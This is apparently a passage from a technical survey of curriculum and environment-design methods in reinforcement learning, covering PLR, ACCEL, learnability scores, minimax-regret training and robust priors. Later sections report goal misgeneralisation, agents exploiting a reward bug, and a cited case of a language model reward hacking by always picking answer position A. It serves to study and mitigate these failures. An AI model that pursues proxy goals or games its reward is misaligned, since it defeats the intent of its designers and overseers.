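PLR can only find levels that its random generator happens to produce. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small changes to levels that have already scored well. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, set out its training loop as part of an extended version:

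1. With probability 1/2, draw a random level. The agent plays it without learning, and the trainer stores it if it deserves replay more than some level already in the buffer.
2. Otherwise, replay a stored level and train the agent on it.
3. Edit the level just replayed, for example by adding or removing a wall.
4. Let the agent play the edited level without learning, and store it by the same rule as in step 1.

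A small edit to a hard maze usually leaves most of the difficulty in place, so repeated edits can fill the buffer with levels so hard that random sampling would almost never produce them. If one random level in 10,000 is useful, PLR has to score about 10,000 to find it, while ACCEL can search small edits of a useful level it already has.

The buffer may fill with levels that are nearly identical, so Teoh and colleagues add a score for novelty. They fit a probability distribution to the states and actions in the agent's recent experience, and a new level counts as novel if the agent's states and actions there are improbable under that distribution. A maze that is hard in a familiar way gets a low novelty score even if its regret is high. Adding this score improved both robust PLR and ACCEL, and gave the best results at the time in three kinds of task.

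### What the scores measure

Jiang and colleagues replaced the original value-loss score in robust PLR because it doesn't generally correspond to regret. They tried two substitutes. Positive value loss counts only the steps at which the agent does better than it predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the agent's average prediction from the highest return it has had in the level. Other researchers score levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level.

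These scores are easiest to compare when success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the agent always predicts its true success probability p throughout the episode. The original value loss then averages 2p(1 − p), and positive value loss averages p(1 − p), the same as learnability. MaxMC is 1 − p after the agent's first success.

| Level | True regret | MaxMC | Value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
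| Solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Solved 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability and worst-case training differ most in the first row. A solvable level that the agent always fails has the highest regret possible, so a regret-maximising opponent would choose it, but its learnability is zero. An agent that gets no reward on the level gets no information about which actions to change. From the agent's results alone, the trainer can't tell this level from an impossible one.

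If the predictions were accurate, MaxMC would be a good estimate of regret for any level the agent has solved at least once. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how the scores behave in practice, using a simulated robot that steers towards a goal with laser-scanner distance readings. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate on it.

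MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. It rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often got high scores. Agents trained this way spent much of their time on levels where they had little left to learn.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't tell how well it is likely to do. A small calculation supports this. Suppose many levels look alike at first and the agent succeeds in 80% of episodes across all of them, so it predicts 0.8 everywhere. If it solves a particular level in a fraction p of episodes, its average positive value loss there is 0.2p. This score favours mastered levels, since it is 0.2 in a level the agent always solves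 and 0.1 in one it solves half the time. MaxMC is 0.2 in every level the agent has ever solved, so it hardly distinguishes between levels.

### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for using p(1 − p). First, it multiplies p, the chance of a successful episode from which the agent can learn, by 1 − p, the room left for improvement. Second, it is the variance of the result, so it is high where the agent is inconsistent. Third, earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues showed that, in two simple settings, choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each training step. An agent with a single parameter z illustrates why. If its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so a small increase in z raises the success rate most in a level that the agent solves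 half the time.

Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically draws 5,000 random levels, plays them with the current agent, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains equally on these levels and new random ones, and the method rebuilds the list after every 50 updates. The extra play is practical because modern simulators run thousands of levels in parallel.

Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a stricter test than the usual few hand-designed levels, which are a poor measure of robustness. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run each agent ten times on each level, and select the few per cent where it succeeds least often. They then run the agent on those levels again and report the new success rate. The rerun is needed because the agent was merely unlucky on some of those levels, so the first results would make it look worse than it is.

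In the single-robot task, the methods had similar success rates over all 10,000 levels, but the agents trained on learnable levels did better on their own worst levels. The same happened in grid mazes, where most methods had scored about the same on the hand-designed levels. The new method also did better with four robots and in a collection of grid worlds with varying rules. Performance on an agent's worst levels is a good measure of robustness as long as the random generator produces the kinds of difficulty that matter, but a trap that occurs in one level in a million will probably not be among the 10,000.

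The most interesting comparison for minimax-Bayes training is the researchers' ideal case, which used the same procedure with 1 − p as the score. They allowed only solvable levels, so the score was close to true regret. Training with this score did as well as training with learnability, both on the worst levels and on the hand-designed ones. It did badly when impossible levels were allowed, because they all received the maximum score of 1. These results are therefore evidence against the usual estimates of regret, but not much evidence against regret itself. Here too, random levels made up half of the training, which probably gave the agent easier practice alongside the levels it always failed.

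Learnability can also misjudge a level. If an agent solves a level 2% of the time and plays it ten times, there is an 82% chance that it never succeeds and the level scores zero. If a coin toss decides the result whatever the agent does, the level gets the highest possible learnability, 0.25, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic levels with only two outcomes, success and failure.

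The learnability score, p(1 − p), can also miss levels that require a rare skill. In mazes where the agent may need to fetch a key, Mead and colleagues found that Sampling For Learnability did poorly, and that PLR did extremely poorly with either positive value loss or MaxMC. Few random mazes require the key, and p(1 − p) depends only on whether the agent reached the goal, so it can't distinguish a maze where the agent got lost from one where it needed a skill it lacks.

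### What the agent memorises about its levels

The sampling rule also affects whether the agent learns a general skill or a separate solution for each level. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sees only the squares next to it, in mazes where blue tiles lead to the goal. If the agent recognises a training maze from its first view, it can ignore the tiles and walk straight to the goal it remembers. In a new maze with the same first view, it then walks to the wrong place.

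They measure this with the mutual information I between the policy and the level, which is how much the agent's choice of actions reveals about which level it is in. The gap between its average return on n training levels and on new levels is at most

√(2D²I/n),

if expected returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2. For 200 equally likely levels and returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.46 when the actions identify the level completely. Halving the information lowers it to 0.33.

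Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and then used a linear classifier to try to identify the current level from the agent's internal activity. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

| How the trainer chose levels | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniformly | 49% |
| By value loss, as in PLR | 35% |
| By how hard the level is to identify | 19% |

Across games and sampling rules, agents whose activity revealed more about the level also had a larger gap between training and test scores (a correlation of 0.6). Two levels can look the same but lead to different rewards, so an agent can predict both exactly only if it knows which one it is in. A very low value loss on a level is therefore a sign that the agent has started to memorise it, and PLR reduces memorisation by replaying such levels less often.

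The bound limits only the gap between training and test scores, so less memorisation doesn't always improve test scores. Choosing the levels that were hardest to identify gave the smallest gap but also the worst test scores, because the agents did badly on both training and test levels.

An adaptive policy is supposed to work out which environment it is in. If the prior contains only 200 levels, the policy can do this well by recognising an irrelevant detail of each level. This is a problem for any prior over a short list of levels, including a worst-case one. Reweighting the list can discourage it, but using a longer list is a more direct solution.

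A longer list must still contain the right kind of levels. Garcin and colleagues built mazes with more moss and less lava near the goal, so a good agent explores mossy areas first. Random generation and ACCEL's edits both break this pattern. Agents trained with such methods scored about the same on training levels and new ones because they did poorly on both.

Their own method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), starts from 512 example levels. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short code and reconstructs the level from that code. Blending the codes of two example levels gives a new level that usually keeps the pattern of moss and lava. DRED stores new levels that the agent has solved at least once and that have a high value loss. It replays mostly the original examples early in training and gradually brings in the generated levels.

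DRED's average return on 2,048 new levels of the same kind was 1.2 times that of the next best method. It solved twice as many levels as the next best method on unusual layouts, and three times as many on mazes nine times as large. A version that used ACCEL's edits instead of the autoencoder came second in every test, as long as it kept the gradual schedule. Simply starting ACCEL from the same 512 levels didn't help much, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from the steady supply of original levels.

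DRED addresses a different problem from minimax-Bayes training, because it assumes that the designers have a sample of levels from the environment where the agent will work. Training on levels close to that sample is evidently better than searching the whole simulator for difficult ones, but designers who have no sample can't tell which generated levels are unlike those the agent will face.

### Learning the sampling distribution by gradient ascent

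PLR's ranks and temperature are rules of thumb, and no theorem says that training with them will settle down. Monette and colleagues do have such a theorem for the learned weights described earlier. Here is their game beside the minimax-Bayes one, for a finite list of levels:

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Monette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chooses | Prior β over the list | Weights y over the list, each at least a small number ξ |
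| Opponent maximises | Σ β(μ) R(π, μ) | Σ y(μ) R(π, μ) + αH(y) |
| Agent minimises | Σ β(μ) R(π, μ) | The same average regret, under y |
| Policy in the theorem | One parameter per history and action | Neural network with smooth activations and limited weights |
| Opponent's step | Add regret, then project | Add regret and the slope of αH, then project |
| Order of iterations for tolerance ε | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁴ |

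The main difference is the entropy term αH(y). Its slope for a level with weight y is −α(ln y + 1), so it pushes weights up most strongly when they are close to zero. The term also changes the solution slightly. In the example with A and B, setting α = 1 leaves the opponent's probability of A at 0.4, but the agent now goes left 44% of the time instead of 40%. Its regret is 3.36 in A and 3.76 in B, so its worst case is 0.16 higher than the minimax value of 3.6.

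In general, the worst-case regret at an exact solution exceeds the minimum by at most α ln n for n levels, which is 0.69 here. In their maze experiments with true regret, Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and an α of about 0.03, so the worst-case regret could exceed the minimum by up to 0.27, on a scale where total failure gives a regret of at most 1.

In return, the policy's worst case becomes a smooth function, without the kinks that complicated the earlier convergence result. The theorem has these assumptions:

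- The number of levels and the length of an episode are finite, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy gives every action at least a probability ζ, and changes smoothly with its parameters.
- Every level keeps a weight of at least ξ.
- The opponent's step size is much larger than the agent's.

Let ℓ be a constant that limits how fast the gradients can change, and Δ the amount by which the first policy falls short of the best one on the opponent's objective. Then some iteration produces a policy at which that objective has a slope below ε, within a number of iterations of order

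Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴).

The number of episodes per iteration also grows, in proportion to 1/ε². Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the total number of episodes by up to 64, compared with 256 for the method without entropy.

The theorem's constants are enormous. ℓ is at least α/ξ, so if each of 4,000 levels keeps at least a tenth of an equal share, ℓ is above 1,000 and ℓ³ is above a billion. The theorem is evidence that the method can converge, but it is little help in estimating how long that takes.

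The version that Monette and colleagues tested departs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem requires a fixed list of levels, but the tested version usually draws new levels at every iteration and replaces low-scoring levels with them, so the game keeps changing. It also uses PPO, a standard training algorithm, with several updates per batch, whereas the theorem allows only one plain gradient step.

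The biggest change is the score. True regret is available only in the simple mazes, so the other experiments mostly use learnability, which is the success rate times the failure rate. With regret, the opponent loses whatever the agent gains, but with learnability both can gain at once. For example, an agent that improves from a 10% success rate to 50% raises the opponent's score from 0.09 to 0.25. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case.

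They compared the practical method with PLR, Sampling For Learnability and random levels, using ten runs each. In Minigrid, the standard grid mazes, it did somewhat better on hand-designed levels. On the worst random levels, the version with true regret clearly outperformed every other method, including those that used learnability. This is consistent with what Rutherford and colleagues found in the ideal case. It is probably the best evidence in this line of work that the minimax-regret objective is worth pursuing when the trainer can compute regret.

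The largest improvement came in XLand-Minigrid, the grid worlds with varying rules, but only with learnability as the score. The published settings for this environment list an α of zero, which removes the entropy term that the theorem relies on. The method took about 3.5 hours per run there, compared with more than nine for Sampling For Learnability.

In the survival game Craftax, an agent can partly succeed at a level, so Monette and colleagues scored each level by how much the agent's return varied between episodes, and reduced the score of levels whose average return was far from typical. With this score, their method and Sampling For Learnability both beat the strongest earlier method by about the same margin, so the score probably mattered more than the learned weights. A fixed list of levels also worked better in Craftax than a changing one, perhaps because the game's random levels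 come from the same distribution as the test levels and most are useful.

### When the agent stops being able to learn

All these methods assume that an agent will improve if it gets the right levels. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) tested this in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles. They trained agents for two billion steps and recorded both the scores and what happened inside the networks.

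PLR earned more reward than training on random levels, but its networks looked less healthy. The agent's internal responses to different situations were more alike, and its value predictions separated good outcomes from bad ones less well. In the most complex puzzles, the parameters also grew the most, and PLR kept replaying levels with a high positive value loss that the agent rarely solved. PLR scores levels using the agent's own value function, so its choice of levels can get worse when that function deteriorates.

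Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed the learner while keeping the level-selection rule the same. They capped the size of the network's parameters and had the value function predict a distribution over ranges of reward instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved PLR, ACCEL and Sampling For Learnability. In the most complex puzzles, most of the gain came from capping the parameters.

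The same changes also helped agents trained on random levels, so adaptive selection can't be the only cause of the damage. The researchers don't claim to have identified the cause, and their evidence covers one family of puzzles and one learning algorithm. The finding still matters for comparing selection rules, because the results can depend on when training stops. When the researchers extended PLR from two billion steps to five billion on the simplest puzzles, the ordinary agent's return fell, while the stabilised agent, with the same replay rule, kept improving.

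## Rare environments and learning the wrong goal

An agent can learn the skills its training levels require and still learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a Procgen video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

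### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, defines it as an agent acting as if it were maximising some other reward R′ in both the training and test environments, when this maximises the intended reward R only in training. R′ is a proxy goal, in this case "go right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test environment, which excludes an agent that misses the coin because it can't make the jump.

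The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so this problem, goal misgeneralisation, differs from goal misspecification, where designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the two separately among the ways AI models become misaligned. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

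For an agent to learn real skills but pursue the wrong goal, its training must be varied enough to teach those skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. These conditions are common, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide reward more often.

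Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. How far the goal moves during training also matters. In a maze game where the cheese appeared only in a region near one corner, agents still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

### What a rare level costs

A level is *separating* if an agent can pursue the proxy there at the expense of the intended goal, and α is the share of such levels in training. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, so α = 0.001. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 1 in those mazes and 0 in the other one, unless it runs into the cheese on the way. Its average is 0.999, compared with 1 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. In general, pursuing the proxy lowers the average reward by at most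 α times the reward at stake.

A loss of 0.001 in average return is easy to miss because, with a discount factor of 0.999, one unnecessary step lowers the return by about the same amount. An agent that always goes to the cheese but takes one step too many therefore has about the same average return as an agent that takes perfect routes to the corner and ignores the cheese. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the first agent still gets nearly the full return, while the second gets almost none. Few training mazes distinguish the two agents, and a batch of 256 has a 77% chance of containing none that do.

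In the earlier example with 405 environments, even a perfectly trained agent neglected the rare environment, because identifying it would have lost too much reward. Here the mouse can see the cheese, so the best policy under the prior is to go to the cheese whenever α is above zero. The agent fails because training stops slightly short of that policy.

A regret-maximising opponent makes separating mazes more common, because the corner policy has a regret of about 1 when the cheese is outside the corner and 0 when it is in the corner. Once these mazes make up half of training, the corner policy's average return falls to 0.5.

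### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. In their setup, C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a higher probability α′ in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

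Their theorem about average return assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that α is at most ε. Some policy then has all three of these properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best.
- It is optimal for the proxy in deployment.
- Its return on the intended goal in deployment is more than α′C below the best.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in each C-distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than C. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share α′ of the levels. With α = ε = 0.001, C = 0.9 and α′ = 1, a policy can be within 0.001 of the best in training and more than 0.9 below it in deployment.

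The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it. Policies that go to the cheese are also within ε of the best, so which kind of policy training produces depends on the network and the training algorithm.

The result for minimax regret is much stronger. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best under every distribution over the levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average under any distribution.

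Neither α nor the proxy appears in this bound, so the trainer doesn't need to know what the proxy is. The converse also holds, because a policy within ε of the best under every distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. If the opponent chooses levels whose regret is up to η below the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many levels, states and actions.
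- The agent observes the level.
- Deployment levels belong to the set from which the opponent can choose, and the agent can train on separating levels once the opponent finds them.
- The reward correctly expresses the intended goal in those levels.

Using the same ε in both theorems makes the comparison too favorable to minimax regret, because coming within ε of the best in every level is far harder than doing so on average. If a policy's average performance is within ε of the best, its average loss in separating levels is at most ε/α, by the same reasoning as Chen and colleagues' bound for rare environments. To keep that loss below 0.1 when α = 0.001, average-case training would have to come within 0.0001 of the best average. Average-case training can therefore work in principle, but the required accuracy becomes impractical as α shrinks. Minimax training instead requires an opponent that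 can find the rare levels.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound then grows by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret achievable in deployment. In the running example with left, right and safe, the minimax regret is 3.6. If deployment is always environment B, an agent that goes right has no regret, so the difference is also 3.6. The agent is therefore guaranteed only 2.4 of the 6 available, which is what the 40:60 mixture earns. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain that once regret is down to the minimax bound everywhere, the opponent picks only levels where regret can't fall further, and learning stagnates.

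### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze where the agent sees the whole grid. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on separating levels. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before domain randomisation stopped producing agents that followed the proxy.

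| Task | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

At smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In separating levels they reached the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, so their low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a loss of skill.

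The researchers compared domain randomisation with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran robust PLR and ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each level, and with regret estimated from the agent's own results. In the corner task, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when 1% of the randomly drawn levels were separating, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. By a rough count from the published settings, an ACCEL run in the corner task draws about 1.6 million random mazes, of which about 16 are separating at the smallest nonzero share. ACCEL can learn the intended goal from so few because it fills its buffer with edited copies of them.

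Longer training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps, a modest increase compared with training for 7.5 times as many steps.

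The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other tasks. In the dish task, the researchers encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in only one, to make the proxy easier to learn. With one channel for each, even domain randomisation was somewhat robust at small shares. That task also had only three training runs per setting. In the corner task, maps of individual agents' performance showed cheese positions where an agent still failed.

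Opponents that minimised return did badly. In the corner task, typically about 80% of the levels they stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents didn't learn to solve even the ordinary levels.

Which proxy an agent learns also depends on what it has learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets, and then tested them with pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. An opponent that finds separating levels late in training may have to undo a goal the agent already has. But the second stage never put the old target beside the new one, as a separating level would, so training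 did not push these agents to give up their old preference.

### Where regret-based training still learned the proxy

Every method in the main comparison failed when the share of separating levels was low enough, partly because the opponent couldn't create such levels itself. Robust PLR relies on the random generator to produce them, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the intended goal even with no separating levels in the original distribution.

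The method depended on designers having made the position of the cheese adjustable. Designers who never suspect that an agent might learn "go right" may build a simulator in which the coin can't move. Going right and reaching the coin then both give zero regret in every available level, so no prior over those levels can favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but differ substantially elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this case may need other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert when it recognises an unfamiliar situation.

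The opponent must also detect the failure when it reaches a separating level. The practical regret estimate was similar to MaxMC, so it was zero in any maze where the mouse had never reached the cheese. The trainer therefore depended on the mouse occasionally finding the cheese by accident.

Accidental success was especially unlikely in the chest task, where separating levels contain only three chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the biased estimate, and suspect that ACCEL's flexibility worsened the result by letting the opponent move further towards the wrong levels. Using exact regret solved the problem, but computing it meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, which isn't feasible in most environments.

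Other scores for choosing levels may have the same weakness, although the study didn't test them. A learnability score would also fail to flag a mouse that always walks to the corner. PAIRED's second agent could reveal the regret, but only if it hasn't learned the same proxy goal from the same levels.

Even exact regret is useful only if the reward is right. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was in position A. All the rewards were correct, but the model learned to pick the position. A question with its correct answer in position B would distinguish answering correctly from picking A, and it's obvious how to reward it. In less clear-cut tasks, designers often didn't have in mind the unusual situations that separate two goals when they wrote the reward,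 so the reward may be wrong there.

A reward error in such a level can do more harm under worst-case training than under average-case training. Suppose that in one maze out of 1,000, a bug rewards the mouse for standing in the corner and not for reaching the cheese. This maze has little effect on average-case training. But a regret-maximising opponent makes it more common for as long as the mouse goes to the cheese there, so the mouse learns to exploit the bug.

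Regret also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal that is merely wasteful from one that does damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the value without the agent is 0. An agent that scores 10 where 100 was possible has done some good, while one that scores −80 where 10 was possible has done harm, yet both have a regret of 90. In the cheese mazes, a mouse that ignores the cheese scores the same as no mouse, so those experiments tested only harmless failures.

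## Limiting how far the prior may move

If an opponent can choose any prior, one maze with a faulty reward can take up a large share of training. Designers who have a rough idea of how common each environment is may prefer to limit how far the prior can move from the one they trust. How far to let it move depends partly on how much harm a wrong prior would do.

### What a slightly wrong prior costs

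Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, answer this for Thompson sampling, the version of posterior sampling used in bandits, where the agent makes a new draw from its beliefs at every step. They compare an agent that starts from the true prior with one that starts from a wrong prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of environments. If the average rewards of the actions within an environment differ by at most B, then over H steps the two agents' expected total rewards differ by at most

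2H²Bε.

The horizon H appears twice in the bound. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's action with an average probability of at most 2ε, so the two agents' histories differ with probability at most 2Hε. When they differ, the agent can lose up to BH.

With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 in the prior reduces the total reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and an error of 0.01 reduces it by at most 2. At 0.05 the bound reaches 10 and is uninformative. With 100 steps, the bound becomes uninformative at 0.005. The bound can't be improved much in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors over problems with very many actions where the loss is about a quarter of the bound.

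A Bayes-optimal policy is less sensitive to errors in the prior. If π is optimal for the wrong prior, any other policy's average advantage over π under that prior is at most zero. In any one environment the advantage lies between −BH and BH, so moving the prior by ε to the true one raises the average by at most 2BHε. With ten steps and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 instead of 2. No such bound holds for every Bayesian algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that always takes a particular action if its prior gives that action any chance of being best, so a tiny change in the prior can completely change what the agent does.

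These bounds apply to average reward, so the agent may still fail completely in a rare environment. They can also be too pessimistic, because total variation ignores how similar two environments are. A prior over friction values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 has the maximum total variation distance, 1, from a prior over 0.11, 0.21 and 0.31, although the same policy would probably suit both.

Designers can sometimes estimate the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six actions and ten steps, in which the rewards of some actions were strongly correlated. An agent that learned only the average rewards performed much worse than one that knew the true prior. After exploring in 5,000 tasks, an agent that also learned the correlations performed nearly as well as the one that knew the true prior.

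### A set of priors, or a cap on the worst case

Γ-minimax, which restricts the opponent to a set Γ of plausible priors, goes back to Herbert Robbins in 1951, according to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022). With regret as the loss, the agent minimises

max over β in Γ of L(π, β).

The designers can define Γ using statements they trust, such as "between 5% and 25% of the floors are wet". *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) uses sets of this kind, which bound probabilities or averages under the prior.

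Suppose a robot has to cross a floor and can't tell whether it is wet before choosing a speed.

| Speed | Utility, dry | Utility, wet | Regret, dry | Regret, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 11 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Steady | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The designers' best guess is that 10% of floors are wet. Under that prior, the average regret is 0.8 for fast, 1.2 for steady and 2.7 for slow, so the Bayes-optimal robot goes fast. If the opponent can choose any prior, it makes 40% of the floors wet. The minimax robot then goes steadily with probability 0.6 and slowly with probability 0.4, so its average regret is 1.8 whether the floor is wet or dry.

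If Γ runs from 5% to 25%, the robot should always go steadily. Its average regret is at most 1.5, compared with 2 for going fast and 2.85 for going slow. If the upper end of Γ were below 17%, the robot should go fast. If it were above 40%, Γ would contain the worst-case prior and the opponent could force a regret of 1.8, the same as with no limits, so a wide Γ may not make the policy any less pessimistic.

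The choice between utility and regret also matters again. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that the two criteria give the same policy under a single prior but can give different policies under several, because the oracle's average utility changes with the prior. With Γ from 5% to 50%, the maximin-utility robot always goes slowly, while the minimax-regret robot still mixes steady and slow.

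Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a different compromise in 1952. The designers keep their best-guess prior and minimise the average regret under it, but only among policies whose regret in every environment stays below a cap.

| Highest regret allowed | Best policy | Average regret with 10% wet floors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fast | 0.80 |
| 5 | 40% fast, 60% steady | 1.04 |
| 3 | Steady | 1.20 |
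| 2.4 | 80% steady, 20% slow | 1.50 |
| 1.8 | 60% steady, 40% slow | 1.80 |

Lowering the worst-case regret from 8 to 3 raises the average regret by 0.4. Lowering it from 3 to 1.8 raises the average by another 0.6, so I expect most designers to stop at 3.

*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that this compromise is equivalent to Γ-minimax with a particular set. Γ contains every prior of the form

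(1 − ε)β₀ + εη,

where β₀ is the trusted prior and the opponent chooses η freely. The agent then minimises (1 − ε) times its average regret under β₀ plus ε times its highest regret. Here, any ε between about 7% and 33% makes steady the best choice. A trainer can use the rule directly, by drawing a share 1 − ε of the episodes from the trusted prior and letting the opponent pick the rest. The maze with the faulty reward can then take up little more than a share ε of training.

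Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, instead limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new prior ν from the trusted one:

Σ ν(μ) ln[ν(μ)/β₀(μ)] ≤ δ.

In the floor example, δ = 0.092 lets the opponent raise the share of wet floors from 10% to 25%. For a fixed policy, the worst prior usually multiplies each environment's trusted probability by a factor proportional to e^(−U/λ), where U is the policy's utility there. Finding that prior therefore requires searching for only one number, λ, even with infinitely many environments. But an environment with no probability under β₀ stays at zero, so this opponent can't test the agent on anything the designers overlooked. The opponent in the Hodges–Lehmann problem can give such an environment positive probability if it is on the opponent's list.

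### An opponent that moves at every step

Robust Markov decision processes sound similar but usually give the opponent far more power. The opponent chooses transition probabilities from an ambiguity set, which might contain every distribution within some distance of an estimate. In the standard version described by Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, each state s and action a has its own ambiguity set P(s, a), and the opponent chooses from each set independently. Researchers call such sets rectangular. The value of a state is then

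v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′)].

This is ordinary dynamic programming with an extra minimisation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, with showing in 2005 that it makes these problems tractable. Without rectangularity, planning becomes much harder. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) note in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* that finding the best memoryless policy for the worse of two known environments is already NP-hard.

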